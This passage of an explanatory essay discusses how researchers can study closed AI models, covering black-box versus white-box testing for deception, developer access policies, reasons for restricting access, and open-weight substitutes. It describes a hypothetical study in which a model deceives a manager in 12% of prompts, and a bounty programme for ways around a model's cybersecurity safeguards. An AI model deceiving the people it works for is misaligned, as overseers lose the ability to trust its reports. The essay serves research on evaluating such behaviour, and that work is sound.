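Whether black-box access is enough depends on what the researchers want to claim. The invented team does not need the weights to show that a model can deceive. But if the team finds no deceptive replies, it has learned only that its 500 prompts did not produce any. With white-box access, the team could use the model's internal calculations to search for prompts that produce them, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. The team still could not prove that no such prompt exists, and researchers do not yet understand a large model's calculations well enough to read its intentions from them.

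OpenAI says it stopped letting new customers fine-tune its models through its self-serve platform in May 2026, and that existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Until then, a second team could still test such a model, but after January it could not repeat the training on the same service to check that the training had caused the behaviour.

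### What developers and governments have adopted

No leading developer appears to have adopted all of these proposals. The closest match to the safe harbour is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models, including, where the risk justifies it, a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

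These promises are substantial, but the developer selects the evaluators, and the code does not define "adequate". The access applies to models on the market, so it offers little to someone who doubts a paper about a retired model. It also covers only severe, large-scale risks, so a study of deceptive bookkeeping might not qualify. The Digital Services Act, which has covered ChatGPT since August 2026, gives researchers a right to data but probably not to a working model.

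In the United States, government testers have gained more than academics. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for their research. For everyone else, it announced a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The programme does not permit university teams to study deception or give them access to retired models.

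In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps replication possible, but Anthropic did not promise to let outsiders use the stored models.

### Why developers limit access

Developers give four main reasons for restricting access: misuse, copying, security and cost. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that controlled access makes misuse much easier to prevent and also helps developers make money. A restriction can serve both purposes, so it is worth asking whether the stated reason applies to the particular study.

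Misuse is a serious reason for restricting cybersecurity or biology research, because the same answer from a model can help both a defender and an attacker. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Researchers can respond that developers already make exceptions for people they trust. For example, Anthropic supplies the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive work. It could offer similar terms to a few universities if they could protect their accounts as well as those partners do.

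A rival can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's replies. This takes a great many replies, so the risk from 500 is negligible. Copying is more of a concern when researchers ask for next-word probabilities, because these reveal much more about the model than the text alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also used these probabilities to detect silent updates. A developer could reduce the conflict between research access and the risk of copying by giving approved researchers the probabilities for a limited number of prompts a day.

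Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had a related purpose. In the system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic explains that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it argued that technical limits would slow down the people most willing to break that rule. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that the company was mainly worried about rivals, especially in China.

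Critics replied that the limits would also keep academics from measuring the model properly or using it for public-interest research. Secrecy made the limits harder for rivals to work around, because they couldn't tell which replies were weakened, but it also misled honest researchers. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned in a statement to Fortune (2026) that they might block harmless requests more often while it refined the system. Researchers are still clearly better off with visible limits, because they can count refusals.

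Security is the strongest reason to withhold a model's weights, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors do not need their own copy. They could send their analysis program to the developer's computers and receive only the results, or work on the developer's premises. These arrangements resemble the clean rooms that social media researchers use, and auditors would probably have the same complaints about slow systems and export restrictions. Both would be safer than sending out the weights, but someone would still have to check that the exported results do not reveal too much about the weights.

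Developers retire many models to save money, since each one occupies expensive chips even if only a few researchers want it. But storing a model's weights costs much less than running it all year, so a developer could reload an old model for a few weeks when enough researchers had asked for it. The developer would also have to maintain the old software, which may be harder than keeping the weights. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity after a shutdown suggests that it can keep at least some old models running for customers who pay enough.

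### What an open-weight model can replace

Kapoor and Narayanan recommended open models after the loss of Codex, and the European Open Source AI Index concludes from the same episode that reproducible research must use strictly open-source models. Researchers can keep running their own copy of an open model whatever the developer does, and a government would also find it hard to take back copies already downloaded. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its model once it publishes the weights.

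An open-weight model is the better choice for many questions. If a team wants to know how training on false answers affects a language model, it can train an open one, examine its internals and share the result. Open models are also capable enough for many such studies. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests.

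Open-weight models are harder to substitute when the question is about a particular closed model. If an open-weight model also deceived the manager in 12% of the invented team's prompts, the match would not show that the closed model deceives for the same reason, or confirm that the team measured it correctly. Two models can easily deceive equally often but on different prompts. If the open model never deceived, that would not refute the team's result either, because models can differ as widely as Gemini and Claude did in the earlier test of harmful examples. An open model would also lack the hidden instructions and filters that surround a closed one.

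Researchers therefore can't always follow the advice to use only open models. Longpre and colleagues note that many prefer to test systems that millions of people already use, because flaws in those systems pose an immediate risk. Michaelov and colleagues take a more workable position, allowing some uses of closed models and asking researchers to justify their choice of model in each study.

An open model can still make a study of a closed one easier to check. The invented team could run its 500 prompts on both and publish all 1,000 replies. If the developer later retired the closed model, a second team could still rerun the prompts on its own copy of the open model. If it found 60 deceptive replies where the first team had found 58, that would be good evidence that the prompts and scoring work as described. If it found only 15, something in the method would need explaining, and the closed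 model's results would deserve less trust until someone found the cause.
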